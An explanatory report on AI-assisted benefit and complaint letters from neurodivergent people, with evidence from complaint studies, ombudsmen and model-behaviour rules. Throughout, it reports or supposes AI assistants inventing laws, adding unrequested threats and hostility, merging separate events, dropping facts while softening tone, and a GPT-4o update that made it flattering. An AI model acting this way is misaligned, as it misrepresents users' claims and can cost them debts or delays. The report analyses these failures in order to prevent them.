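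For a long letter, the assistant can present one change at a time, starting with those that could affect the decision, and save the user's place if they stop. *LaMPost* (2022) notes that some adults with dyslexia use text-to-speech, but that such aids can make writing slower and more complex. Hearing two whole letters in a row would also make the user hold the first in memory, so the assistant should read out each original phrase together with its rewrite. In the invented case, a user with the energy to check only one thing should check the number of days, because that could decide the award.

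## How institutions respond to letters written with AI

The result of sending a letter written with AI depends on who or what reads it. In the largest study so far, American financial firms were more likely to give customers all or part of what they wanted when AI had probably helped write the complaint. Yet ombudsmen and regulators report that AI-written letters can be slow to deal with and sometimes harm the sender's own case. Both can be true, since clearer wording may help some complaints while invented laws and needless pages delay others.

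### A million complaints about financial firms

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, by Shin, Kim and Shin, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that people sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, between March 2015 and March 2024. The firm concerned has to respond to each complaint, and may offer money, another remedy such as a changed loan, or only an explanation. The paper counted the first two as relief.

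A commercial AI detector gave each complaint a score from 0 to 100. The researchers labelled those scoring 99 or more "likely AI" and those scoring 5 or less "likely human". Hardly any complaints reached 99 before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and those that did were false alarms. By March 2024, 9.8% did. A second commercial detector gave the same result 94.1% of the time, which is reassuring but doesn't prove either was right, because both could make the same mistake.

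After ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief in 49.3% of complaints likely written with AI and 39.9% of those likely written without it. People who use AI may have stronger cases or complain about different things, so this gap doesn't show that AI caused the better results.

To deal with this, the researchers used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the outcome only by affecting whether people use AI. They chose the share of homes in the complainant's postal area with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home, both of which predicted AI use. They took the part of each person's AI use that their first model could not explain and added it to a second model, as a stand-in for hidden differences between people who do and don't use AI. The second model also allowed for the month, state, product and type of problem, and for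 local income and education. In this model, using AI raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

The estimate depends on the assumption that internet access and language in an area influence relief only through AI use. Shin and colleagues checked this with 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT and found that neither feature predicted relief. This supports the assumption but can't prove it, because some other link could have appeared after 2022. For instance, companies that write complaints for a fee might have become more active in the same areas. AI may also have led to complaints from people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and their cases may differ from the rest.

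The researchers attribute the gain to presentation, since the gain remained after they controlled for each complaint's subject. But they measured content with MiniLM, the embedding model used in the student-essay study, and it would probably have missed a change from "the bank often charged me" to "the bank always charged me".

### Three experiments on presentation

The experiments are better evidence about presentation. In each one, people imagined handling complaints for a firm, read several, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Some complaints were originals, and others were versions that ChatGPT had edited.

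| Participants | Editing | Average gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | For clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 |
| 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same edited complaints | 0.32 |
| 406 people who had worked in finance | For clarity, with length matched | 0.17 |

A pilot study helps put these seemingly small gains in context. Its participants rated real complaints that had won money 0.53 points higher than those that had not. Editing raised ratings by between a third and three-fifths of that difference. The smaller gain in the third experiment suggests that extra length may have helped in the other two, although the third also used different complaints.

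Shin and colleagues describe the original and edited versions as having the same facts. However, readers in the pilot study that tested the edits were asked about clarity, coherence and professionalism, not whether any facts had changed. Changing only one quality of a text also proved hard. Unedited complaints scored 4.16 out of 7 for professionalism, and edited ones scored about 5.9 whether the researchers had asked for clarity, coherence or professionalism. A user who asks an assistant only to make a letter clearer will probably also get a more formal one.

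The study suggests that presentation can affect a decision, and that neurodivergent people have a practical reason to want help with it. But it did not identify neurodivergent writers, and it looked at complaints to firms, which can settle a complaint to keep a customer happy. A benefits office has to apply points and thresholds, so polish may count for less there. The data also end in March 2024, when fewer than one complaint in ten was likely written with AI. If most people now send polished letters, a polished letter may no longer stand out. The study also warns that firms might begin to discount complaints they believe AI wrote.

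### What ombudsmen and regulators report

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms. In a submission to a regulator's review, the Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments, the first view a caseworker gives on a complaint. It called this "early small sample analysis" and did not give the sample size or explain how it recognised AI use. A month later its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), wrote in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI appeared to have generated or "heavily assisted" up to a third of responses in a small sample. If both estimates came from the same sample, the claim became stronger even though no AI assistant had rewritten it.

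The ombudsman service has seen submissions that were too long, made no sense, or cited laws and past decisions that did not exist. The longest came from paid representatives, who sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. The service also welcomes some uses of AI. Harris writes that AI can make a significant difference for people with "neurodevelopmental issues" by helping them describe complex experiences more clearly. This is an official's observation, not backed by figures, but it is one of the few statements from any institution about neurodivergent people who write with AI.

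The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. The ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* attributes the rise partly to AI tools that told people about the office. Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because the person had not first contacted the institution concerned. Another 2,249 complaints were outside the ombudsman's powers, and many of these had nothing to do with EU institutions. However, the office opened 19% more inquiries, so some of the extra complaints deserved attention. It also received several mass complaints about political events, which people could have organised without AI.

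Complaints to the EU's data protection supervisor rose even more sharply, from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The supervisor linked the rise to AI and other automated tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Complaints bodies count the complaints they receive, but usually have only an impression of how many are due to AI. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI. Rosenbaum calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal", though he would be surprised if AI had no effect, and he notes that people may also have more to complain about. One sharp swing had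 another cause, as the Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for part of 2023 and complaints surged when it returned.

Freedom of information requests, which people use to ask public bodies for information they hold, have also increased. In Local Government Lawyer, three lawyers from Sharpe Pritchard, a firm that sells advice on handling them, report that requests to UK government bodies rose from just under 15,000 a quarter in 2022 to over 24,000 in 2025. They suspect that AI is partly responsible but acknowledge that nobody knows what share of the requests it wrote.

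*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey. It defines "flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a service. The researchers considered 2,288 services across 12 countries and found 84 cases in 11 countries. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI.

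Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied and more numerous in 60%, with both changes in half. German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. Officials blamed AI in 69% of cases, and only outside sources did so in the rest. These percentages cover only cases that met the researchers' conditions, so they don't measure how common flooding is across public services. The researchers make no claim about how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT came out.

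They argue that if AI were not involved, officials in many countries and services would all have had to make the same mistake independently. This is a reasonable point, but officials read the same news and may settle on the same explanation. Australia's federal information requests are one of the 84 cases. Ministers there cited automated requests in support of changes to the law, but The Nightly reported that the federal police had not detected any, and officials from two large departments could not give a Senate inquiry evidence of them. This is weak evidence that nobody used AI, since a short AI-written request can look like any other, but it does show that the ministers' explanation went beyond what these agencies could support.

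AI has probably increased demand in some places, by an unknown amount. There is stronger evidence that some AI-written letters are long and contain false legal claims, because staff can see this in the letters themselves. Such reports were still appearing in November 2026, when TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* described British public servants blaming chatbots for more numerous and longer complaints.

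### What institutions do about it

Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures. In 14 cases they made submitting something harder, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers most affect poorer and more vulnerable people. Governments can introduce fees, limits and compulsory appointments quickly, whereas redesigning a service takes years. An office that responded to long AI-written letters by requiring a telephone call would shut out some of the people who most need help with writing.

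The European Ombudsman chose a milder barrier. From October 2025 it stopped registering complaints sent by email and instead sent a standard reply directing people to an online form. The share of complaints outside its powers fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. The office calls the change decisive. The form probably helped people see whether they had the right office. But the office also stopped counting emailed complaints, including those from people who gave up when they saw another form, and the figures don't separate these effects.

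On 6 May 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information requests in the UK, published guidance for public authorities based on reports from staff who handle requests (ICO, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). In *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the ICO tells authorities that neither using AI nor making mistakes about the law in itself makes a request invalid. Staff may politely point out an error, and should help the person narrow a request that is too broad. They can still refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, repeats an earlier one, or is meant only to disrupt their work. This is a sensible rule for other letters too, because it has staff judge what the person is asking for instead of how they produced the text.

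### How additions harm the user's own case

Suppose an assistant had tried to strengthen the invented draft about food:

> I am writing to make a formal complaint about your unlawful and repeated demands. The law forbids you to ask a claimant the same question twice. Send me every record you hold about me within seven days, or I will take this matter to the ombudsman. I have significant difficulties with food.

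The user wrote none of this. Each addition could cause a different problem.

| Addition | What the office may do | What it may cost the user |
|---|---|---|
| A formal complaint | Pass the letter to a complaints team | The team deciding the claim may not see the answer about food |
| An invented law | Check it and write back to correct it | Time, and some trust in the rest of the letter |
| A demand for every record | Start a separate search | A pile of documents instead of a reason for the question |
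| A threat to go to the ombudsman | Reply defensively, or leave the matter for the ombudsman | The chance of a quick, informal answer |
| "Significant difficulties" | Ask how often, and what help the user needs | Another round of questions, or a decision without the number of days |

Such delays can arise with information requests. Authorities normally have 20 working days to answer, but *New ICO guidance* (2026), from mySociety, a British charity that helps people make these requests, explains that the count starts again if staff have to ask what the person meant. A broad request may also exceed the cost limit, and the Scottish Information Commissioner warns that an authority might refuse an AI-drafted request for this reason. If an assistant asks for "all correspondence, notes and records" to be thorough, the user may therefore get nothing, even when a request for one letter would have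 succeeded.

False legal claims are hard for users to catch because they look like expertise, and they can start baseless disputes. According to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*, some complaints to Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman in 2025 began when people doubted the pension service because its answer differed from an AI tool's. An assistant should cite a law only if it has checked the text and the law affects what the user is asking for. Even a correct citation may add nothing, because the office already knows its own rules on daily living. It doesn't know how many days the sister has to phone.

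Of the things AI can add to a letter, escalation is the most likely to change what happens next. The Financial Ombudsman Service reports that heavy use of AI in some types of case has made people take more entrenched positions, so more cases go to an ombudsman for a final decision. It also reports mistaken complaints about the service itself as a result of AI use. The cause is uncertain, because people in bitter disputes may be more likely to use AI. In schools, the Sharpe Pritchard lawyers describe AI-written complaints from parents as more antagonistic and more likely to threaten legal action, which makes an amicable solution harder. Models tend to find fault with a direct writer's blunt remarks and soften them, but a model acting as a complaint writer may add hostility that the user never felt.

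Some threats are justified. If an office has ignored two letters, the user may well want to mention the ombudsman, and the assistant should help them do it. The problem arises when the assistant decides to add a threat because complaint letters often contain one.

### A short letter for a caseworker

The ICO's suggested advice for people using AI is to ask only for what they want, keep the request clear and concise, and check the facts and tone. The Financial Ombudsman Service also prefers organised, accurate submissions that describe the consumer's experience in their "authentic voice". These preferences come from people who regularly read such letters, but no trial seems to have compared short and long letters from neurodivergent claimants.

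A caseworker needs to find the right file, see what the letter is about, and know what the writer wants. So a useful letter has a reference number, the subject, the facts that bear on the decision, and the request. It might also list any documents the user is sending. For the invented case, with a made-up reference number, it could read:

> Reference: 4471  
> About: daily life form due 14 March
>
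> I can cook pasta, but about four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones. I told you this last year.
>
> Please tell me why you are asking again.

The assistant can copy the reference and date in the heading from the office's letter, so the heading adds no new claim by the user. If the user finds telephone calls difficult, the letter could include "Please reply in writing", but the assistant should ask before adding it. The assistant also needs the user's agreement to set a deadline for a reply, since a deadline is a demand.

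A short letter can still include the relevant evidence. If the user has burned themselves twice while cooking, that belongs in their answer about preparing food, even if it takes another paragraph. A general account of how hard bureaucracy is for autistic people probably doesn't belong, unless it explains something the office has to decide. A few more words can make a muddled complaint easier to follow, while 200 pages of repetition make its point hard to find. This difference helps reconcile the complaints about overlong submissions with the experiments, where longer versions may have done slightly better.

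When the background is long, the assistant can put the request and main facts on the first page, followed by the history in date order. It should keep separate events separate. The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers list errors that institutions have to deal with, including AI complaints that merge different incidents into one story. An assistant could easily combine a user's two similar telephone calls into a single call that never happened.

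### When the institution also uses AI

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge. Most of the tools handled one step, such as looking for fake medical certificates or gauging opinion across many public comments. The ICO suggests that authorities could use AI to sort requests, find information and draft replies. The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers cite a report that about 40 schools use an AI platform to log and manage complaints, and warn that such tools may miss nuance or an equality issue. The European Ombudsman's office has looked at using AI to summarise large documents, but not to take decisions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The Financial Ombudsman Service says that people will still make its decisions.

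A human decision can still depend on a machine's summary. The user's assistant might preserve "about four days in seven I don't eat unless my sister phones", but the office's software might shorten it to "claimant can cook and has family support". An official who reads only the summary would miss the main evidence, and the user would not know why. This is a realistic risk because the models that summarised medical and scientific texts lost qualifiers and broadened claims. However, no published study seems to have measured it in benefit files.

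Sorting may also send a letter to the wrong queue before anyone reads it. The Financial Ombudsman Service worries that rigid or opaque systems at financial firms could filter out complex cases or unusual forms of vulnerability. It wants firms to show that their systems find vulnerable customers, and to let people ask for a human review. Some firms also use sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotion in a text. This could be a poor guide to urgency, because a frightened person who writes calmly and factually that they are not eating might wait behind someone who writes angrily about a late statement.

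Headings that match the office's own categories, such as "Eating and drinking", might make a letter easier for people and programs to sort. The user can also compare the decision letter with what they sent. If the office has written that the user "can prepare meals", the user can point to the sentence about pasta in their own letter and ask for a correction. Under the ICO's guidance, information law covers what an authority's staff generate with AI for work, as well as the prompts. Someone who wants a summary of their own file would normally use data protection law instead.

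### Consultations on special educational needs

Consultations raise the same issue on a larger scale, because officials may have thousands of answers to read. In September 2026 the website Special Needs Jungle published a guest post about consultations on special educational needs, *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to “algorithmic silencing”*. Tirraoro (2026) presents it as an "ADHD mum" asking whether AI analysis could silence neurodivergent people. The post doesn't establish that this has happened.

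The concern has some basis in how officials have handled other consultations. England's Department for Education confirmed that it had used AI to analyse responses to its curriculum review, and Tes, a magazine for teachers, asked why the department had not told respondents. A spokesperson said there were safeguards to prevent bias. A headteachers' leader welcomed the department's assurance that people had led the analysis and its promise to publish details of the process.

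A tool that groups answers by theme could fail neurodivergent respondents. It might put an unusual experience into the nearest common category, or leave it out of the summary because only a few people mentioned it. It might take a literal remark as a joke, as GPT-4o did in Haroon's study. When it shortens a long, indirect answer, it may cut the main point. Human analysts make such mistakes too, particularly when they are tired, so a useful test would compare the two methods on the same answers.

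Assistants could add to the problem if many autistic people have similar models tidy their answers, because the results may start to sound alike, as the revised student essays did. Officials might then mistake separate experiences for an organised campaign. Schmitz and colleagues found cases in Germany and Japan in which authorities dismissed consultation responses in batches. A respondent who keeps one concrete event in their own words, such as what happened when a school changed a timetable without warning, gives officials something a template would not contain.

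The education department's 2026 consultation on special needs reform accepts both written and non-written responses, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs*. This could help people who find writing difficult, although officials may still turn a recording into text and summarise it. The department could check its method by showing neurodivergent respondents the summaries of their responses and asking what is missing.

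### Detectors and false alarms

Some organisations may try to identify AI-written letters instead of reading them more carefully. The Sharpe Pritchard lawyers mention detection tools, word limits and declarations of AI use as measures that public bodies may have considered. The next section discusses whether users should disclose that they used AI, but a detector could label a letter as AI-written whether or not they do.

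The detector in the financial study was good enough to reveal a trend across a million complaints, but judging one person's letter is much harder. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that finds 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 would produce 18 false alarms, so one flagged letter in six would come from someone who wrote it without AI. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the 900, it would produce 90 false alarms, and half the flagged letters would be written by people without AI. Shin and colleagues found more false alarms when they lowered their threshold from 99% to 80% or 70%, so an office that wanted to catch more AI text would also wrongly accuse more people.

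Neurodivergent writers might be falsely flagged more often. Some autistic people use formal or repetitive phrasing, and a dyslexic writer may rely on standard sentences that have worked before. A detection program, or an official judging by eye, could mistake either for AI text. The complaints in the financial study don't record the writer's neurotype, so its false alarms can't show whether this happens. Researchers could find out by comparing how often detectors flag letters that neurodivergent and neurotypical people wrote before ChatGPT's release, since nearly all of those flags would be mistakes.

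Even a perfect AI detector would give the office little evidence about whether a claim is true. It would flag a letter in which AI had faithfully reordered a dyslexic person's notes, and pass one that a person had made up without AI. The office would learn more about the claim in the invented letter by asking the sister how often she has to phone.

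## Honesty, authorship and disclosure when an assistant writes for someone

A letter goes out in the user's name even if an assistant chose most of the words. Some professions that speak or write for others have rules about what a helper may add, argue or decide. Interpreters, advocates and support workers each do part of what an assistant does, and each would treat the invented draft differently.

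### Interpreters, advocates and support workers

The code of Britain's National Register of Public Service Interpreters requires members to interpret "without adding, omitting or changing anything". They don't take sides, and they may interrupt only for a few reasons, such as to ask what a speaker meant or to warn that a listener may have missed a cultural inference. Under this code, an interpreter would keep both "I can cook pasta" and "Why are you asking again?" The interpreter could still point out that an official may take the question as a complaint.

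An advocate argues for the client. Barristers in England and Wales must promote a client's interests "fearlessly and by all proper and lawful means", but must not "knowingly or recklessly mislead" the court. They can't put a fact in a document unless their client's instructions support it. Within those limits, they choose what to emphasise. An advocate would probably start with the sister's phone calls, and might not mention pasta unless somebody asked about cooking.

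A support worker helps a person make a choice and express it. Codes for this work vary between countries, but the United Nations committee on disability rights gave the central principle in 2014: support "should never amount to substitute decision-making". English law has a similar rule in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which forbids treating a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise. A support worker would explain what an official might infer from the sentence about pasta, then let the user decide whether to add to it.

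An assistant needs some of the duties of an interpreter, an advocate and a support worker, but it can't follow all of them at once. An interpreter is impartial, whereas someone asking for help with a benefit claim reasonably expects the assistant to be on their side. Advocates tend not to volunteer awkward facts, which conflicts with the interpreter's duty to omit nothing. A support worker may ask questions that bring out new evidence, but an interpreter would leave those questions to the official.

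The conflicts are easier to manage if each duty governs a different part of the job. The user decides what the letter is for, with as much explanation as they want. The assistant treats their facts as an interpreter would, and argues only as far as the user asks. No rule for the assistant can make it accountable in the way a barrister or registered interpreter is. A client can report either of them to a professional body that can end their career, and there is no such body for chatbots.

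### Facilitated communication

Helpers can be sincere and still be wrong about whose message they are conveying. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed the technique in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States around 1990. Autistic people who had never used language seemed to produce fluent sentences and schoolwork.

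An ordinary session can't show who is writing, because the facilitator usually knows the answers too. Researchers solved this by showing the person and the facilitator different things. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people and nine facilitators at a centre in New York State. Each pair looked at pictures of everyday objects, and the person then typed the object's name with the facilitator's support. Sometimes both saw the same picture, and sometimes they saw different ones without knowing it. Nobody typed the right name unless the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word sometimes named the facilitator's picture.

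In another case from that period, a teenager in Maine had apparently typed that members of her family had sexually abused her, and the authorities removed her from her home. Howard Shane, a speech-language pathologist, tested her with her facilitator, Janyce Boynton. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton had not known that she was choosing the letters. She accepted the result, stopped using the technique and later campaigned against it.

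Supporters of facilitated communication rightly objected that tests make people anxious and that a wrong answer doesn't prove someone has nothing to say. But anxiety could explain only a blank or a random word, not a word that matches a picture the typist never saw. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association has told its members since 2018 not to use the technique. The evidence against it doesn't apply to communication devices that people operate without someone guiding their hand.

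The user of an assistant is in a much stronger position because they can read the letter and reject it. But a tired user may approve a fluent letter whose facts or aims came from the assistant, and either failure would look like a success to an outsider.

An equivalent test would give the user and the assistant different information. Each participant could get a card describing an invented claimant who, on about four days in seven, doesn't eat unless a sister phones. The researchers would put different facts in the assistant's memory of earlier chats, such as two days in seven and visits from a neighbour. The participant would write a rough draft from the card, let the assistant rewrite it, make any changes they wanted and approve the result. For other participants, the researchers would swap the two sets of facts.

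If the user is the author, the facts in the approved letter depend on what only the user knows, and not on information that only the assistant has. In tests of facilitated communication, the facts in the typed messages depended instead on what only the facilitator knew. A fact in the letter is an invention if it came from neither the user's knowledge nor the assistant's information.

The same design can test purpose, if the participant reads on the card that the claimant wants a reason and not a formal complaint. Researchers could also test for stereotypes by changing only the diagnosis in the assistant's memory, so that any change in the number of days would come from the model's assumptions. Nobody seems to have published such a test. It would probably exaggerate the risk somewhat, since people know their own lives better than they know details from a card.

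### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets strict honesty rules for its model, Claude, but they cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it argues for a position it wouldn't endorse, because both Claude and the user know the essay doesn't necessarily express Claude's own view.

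A benefit claim fits this distinction awkwardly. The official who reads it takes it as a sincere statement from the user, not from Claude, so the honesty rules don't settle whether Claude may help write a false one. Anthropic leaves such cases to the rules on avoiding harm, which say that Claude should not produce deceptive documents or help people who are trying to deceive. Applying those rules requires judging how likely and severe the harm is, whether there is consent, and who is vulnerable. The rules also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests, so an exaggeration Claude added on its own would be worse than one the user asked for.

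The document also covers divided loyalty. It calls the user a "principal", meaning someone on whose behalf Claude acts, and the benefits office would not be one. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". Even when Claude translates, the document treats the person who wanted the translation as the principal and the other party as an outsider. This is closer to the advocate's position than to the interpreter's. Claude should also respect choices that are the user's to make, ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

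OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty means the model is truthful about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to the support worker's duty. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, so it could extend to the official who must rely on a letter.

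OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the previous edition, had a detailed rule against lying. By default, the model was not to mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information. But the rule defined withholding by its effect on the user's understanding, so it did not clearly cover facts left out of a letter to someone else. A user could also override the rule with an explicit instruction, though OpenAI warned that using a model's output to mislead others might break its usage policies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that users can still override principles at this level, and that the rules above them now put more emphasis on not breaking the law.

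An AI company's published rules don't guarantee that its models will follow them. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude might not always live up to the document. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o too eager to agree and flatter, although the Spec prohibited this. A model with that fault would be bad at judging a user's request to exaggerate.

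### "Soften my anger"

Suppose the user's draft had included "Stop wasting my time." Both companies' rules allow the assistant to soften this on request, because the user chooses the tone. The user may still want the office to know they are unhappy, so the assistant should keep that unless the user wants it removed.

When an assistant takes the anger out of a message, it often takes out a fact too. Ma and colleagues quote an autistic user who wanted to tell a colleague that the user had contacted him three times in a week and that the people relying on the user were furious. In the quoted part of its version, ChatGPT calmly explains that the user's side is working and asks the colleague to take the lead, but mentions neither the three contacts nor the furious people. The quotation is abridged, so these details may appear elsewhere in the message, but a complaint needs facts such as a record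 of earlier contact.

If the user hasn't asked for a softer tone, the assistant can offer one. According to Mowshowitz, the current Model Spec includes a similar case, in which a user might on reflection regret an angry email. Under the Spec, the model can raise this possibility but must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. So an assistant can ask "Do you want to keep this line?", but it shouldn't silently delete the line because most people would later be glad. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The two remaining requests are harder than this one.

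### "Make my condition sound worse"

This request could come from someone who wants to cheat or from someone who has understated their difficulties. People who mask are used to describing their best days, and an answer such as "I manage" may leave out most of what the office needs to know. The assistant should start by asking what happens on a bad day, how often bad days happen, and what help the user needs. If the answers describe more difficulty than the draft does, the assistant should revise the letter to match them.

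The assistant can also legitimately choose what to emphasize. It can put the sister's phone calls first, or replace "a bit of trouble with meals" with a description of what happens. It should not change "about four days in seven" to "six days in seven", or write that the user can't cook.

Under Anthropic's rules, the assistant should refuse those changes because of the harm to the user and to public funds. Under OpenAI's rules, the user could override the default against misleading people, but not the higher-level rules on illegal conduct. In a clear case, the result is probably the same. The case is less clear when a user replies, "Fine, it's six days," because the assistant can't check this. Anthropic accepts that Claude may act on a sensible reading of what it has been told, and that a user who gives false information takes on at least part of the responsibility. But if the number changed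 right after the assistant explained the points threshold, the assistant should still ask one neutral question, such as whether the user has kept a note of the days.

### "Leave out a fact that hurts my claim"

The assistant can leave out facts that don't bear on the question, such as a quarrel with the user's sister about money when the form asks about eating. It should keep "I can cook pasta" if the form asks about preparing food, because an answer that lists only the failures would mislead the office. If the sister has since moved in and the user now eats every day without prompting, leaving that out would make the rest of the answer false.

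The comparison with a barrister doesn't hold here, because a benefit claimant has much less room for tactical silence than a defendant in a criminal trial. A defence barrister may stay silent about an old conviction that the prosecution hasn't found, as long as they don't claim that the client's record is clean, because the prosecution has to prove its case. A benefit claimant has to answer the questions on the form and report relevant changes afterwards.

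The assistant should explain this before refusing anything, because the user may not know that an omission can count against them. The 2025 Spec required models to be open about the possible side effects of their advice, and to give legal information but leave definitive legal advice to a professional. Following this guidance, the assistant can explain the duty to report changes, offer to write the true version, and suggest a welfare-rights adviser if the user is unsure whether a change matters.

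### Who answers for a false statement

In Great Britain, the claimant is usually legally responsible for a false statement in a benefit claim. Under the Social Security Administration Act 1992, a person who dishonestly makes a false statement to obtain a benefit can go to prison for up to seven years. The offence also covers dishonestly failing to report a change promptly. It applies to statements made to get a benefit for another person, so a friend who knowingly writes lies on the form can also be prosecuted. An AI assistant cannot be convicted because it is not a legal person.

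If the assistant changed "about four days in seven" to "six days in seven" and the user sent the form without noticing, a prosecutor would struggle to prove dishonesty because the user believed it was true. But the same Act lets the department recover money it overpaid because someone misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact, "whether fraudulently or otherwise". An honest mistake can therefore leave the user with a debt. People who negligently give wrong information and don't take reasonable steps to correct it can also face a small civil penalty. It is unclear how a tribunal would apply "negligently" to a dyslexic claimant who relied on an assistant because they could not check a long text.

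In 2005 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a mother with learning disabilities who had not told the benefits office that her children had gone into care. It held that the office could recover the overpaid benefits because she knew her children were in care, even if she had not understood that this mattered.

A user might try to recover their loss from the company behind the assistant, but this would be a separate dispute and wouldn't normally cancel the debt. They would have a stronger case if the office's own chatbot had misled them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case is not binding in Britain, and it concerned a company's statements to a customer, not a customer's statements to an office.

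The user therefore has a strong legal reason to check the facts that decide the claim, whatever they think of the style. They also have a reason to keep their original draft, which may help to show in a dispute that they wrote "about four days in seven" and that the error came later.

### The argument about masking

A letter can be true in every detail and still mislead because it is so well written. An official may assume that whoever wrote it finds letters easy. If the user struggles with them, the assistant has masked that difficulty. Ma and colleagues call this "automated masking", and some of the users they quote felt they had lost their own voice.

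The argument for polishing is still strong. The user in the invented case needs their payments to continue, and no letter they write by 14 March will change how the office treats autistic people. Readers judge blunt writers harshly, and tidier complaints did better in experiments. People with money hire solicitors to write their letters without being told to be more authentic. Denying disabled people the same help to preserve their real voice would be unfair, and patronising if they had asked for it.

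Polishing a user's messages may do harm over time, both to the user and to other people. Ma and colleagues argue that when a polished message works, the user may conclude that their natural way of writing is inadequate. If most autistic claimants send letters that read like everyone else's, staff also get little practice in reading letters that don't, and a claimant without an assistant looks worse by comparison. Autistic claimants still have to do the adapting, which is the imbalance Milton described.

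Officials can see when a solicitor wrote a letter, so they don't take it as a sample of the client's own writing, but they may not know when an assistant wrote one. This weakens the comparison with solicitors. PIP doesn't score writing, but it does score reading, speaking and dealing with other people. An assessor could easily infer these abilities from a fluent letter, much as another assessor took a man's A-levels as a sign that he was able.

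Most of this harm seems avoidable without giving up the polish. The letter can state the difficulty that its style hides, for example with "This letter took me two evenings, and I could not have written it without help", if that is true. The assistant can also polish only the covering note and leave the account of daily life in the user's own words, so that the evidence still sounds like them.

Ma and colleagues suggest that tools could annotate autistic writing instead of smoothing it out, with a label to explain that directness shows honesty and not aggression. In a letter, this might be a single line, such as "I write directly and don't mean to be rude." This is a good idea for users who want it, because the reader then has to make some effort as well as the writer. But it hasn't been tested on officials. It might also draw their attention to a tone they would otherwise have ignored, and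 including it means disclosing something personal.

Ma's team also proposes "beneficial friction", which requires users to outline a task before the assistant writes anything, so that they don't lose the ability to plan. This could be a serious obstacle for someone with ADHD who uses an assistant because they can't get started. Anthropic has a better test, which is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant. Many people would be happy never to write another benefits letter, but someone who has told the assistant that they want to manage their own emails again has asked for help doing it themselves.

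### Reasonable adjustments

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies and businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments when their way of doing things puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. This duty still applies when a disabled person sends a well-written letter. If the disadvantage comes from how information is provided, the adjustments include providing it in an accessible format. Organisations can't charge the disabled person for adjustments, and they must anticipate what disabled people in general will need instead of waiting for each of them to complain.

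Under the Act, a person is disabled if an impairment has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on their ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. Many autistic people and people with ADHD or dyslexia meet this definition, but a diagnosis doesn't guarantee it, and someone without a diagnosis can still qualify.

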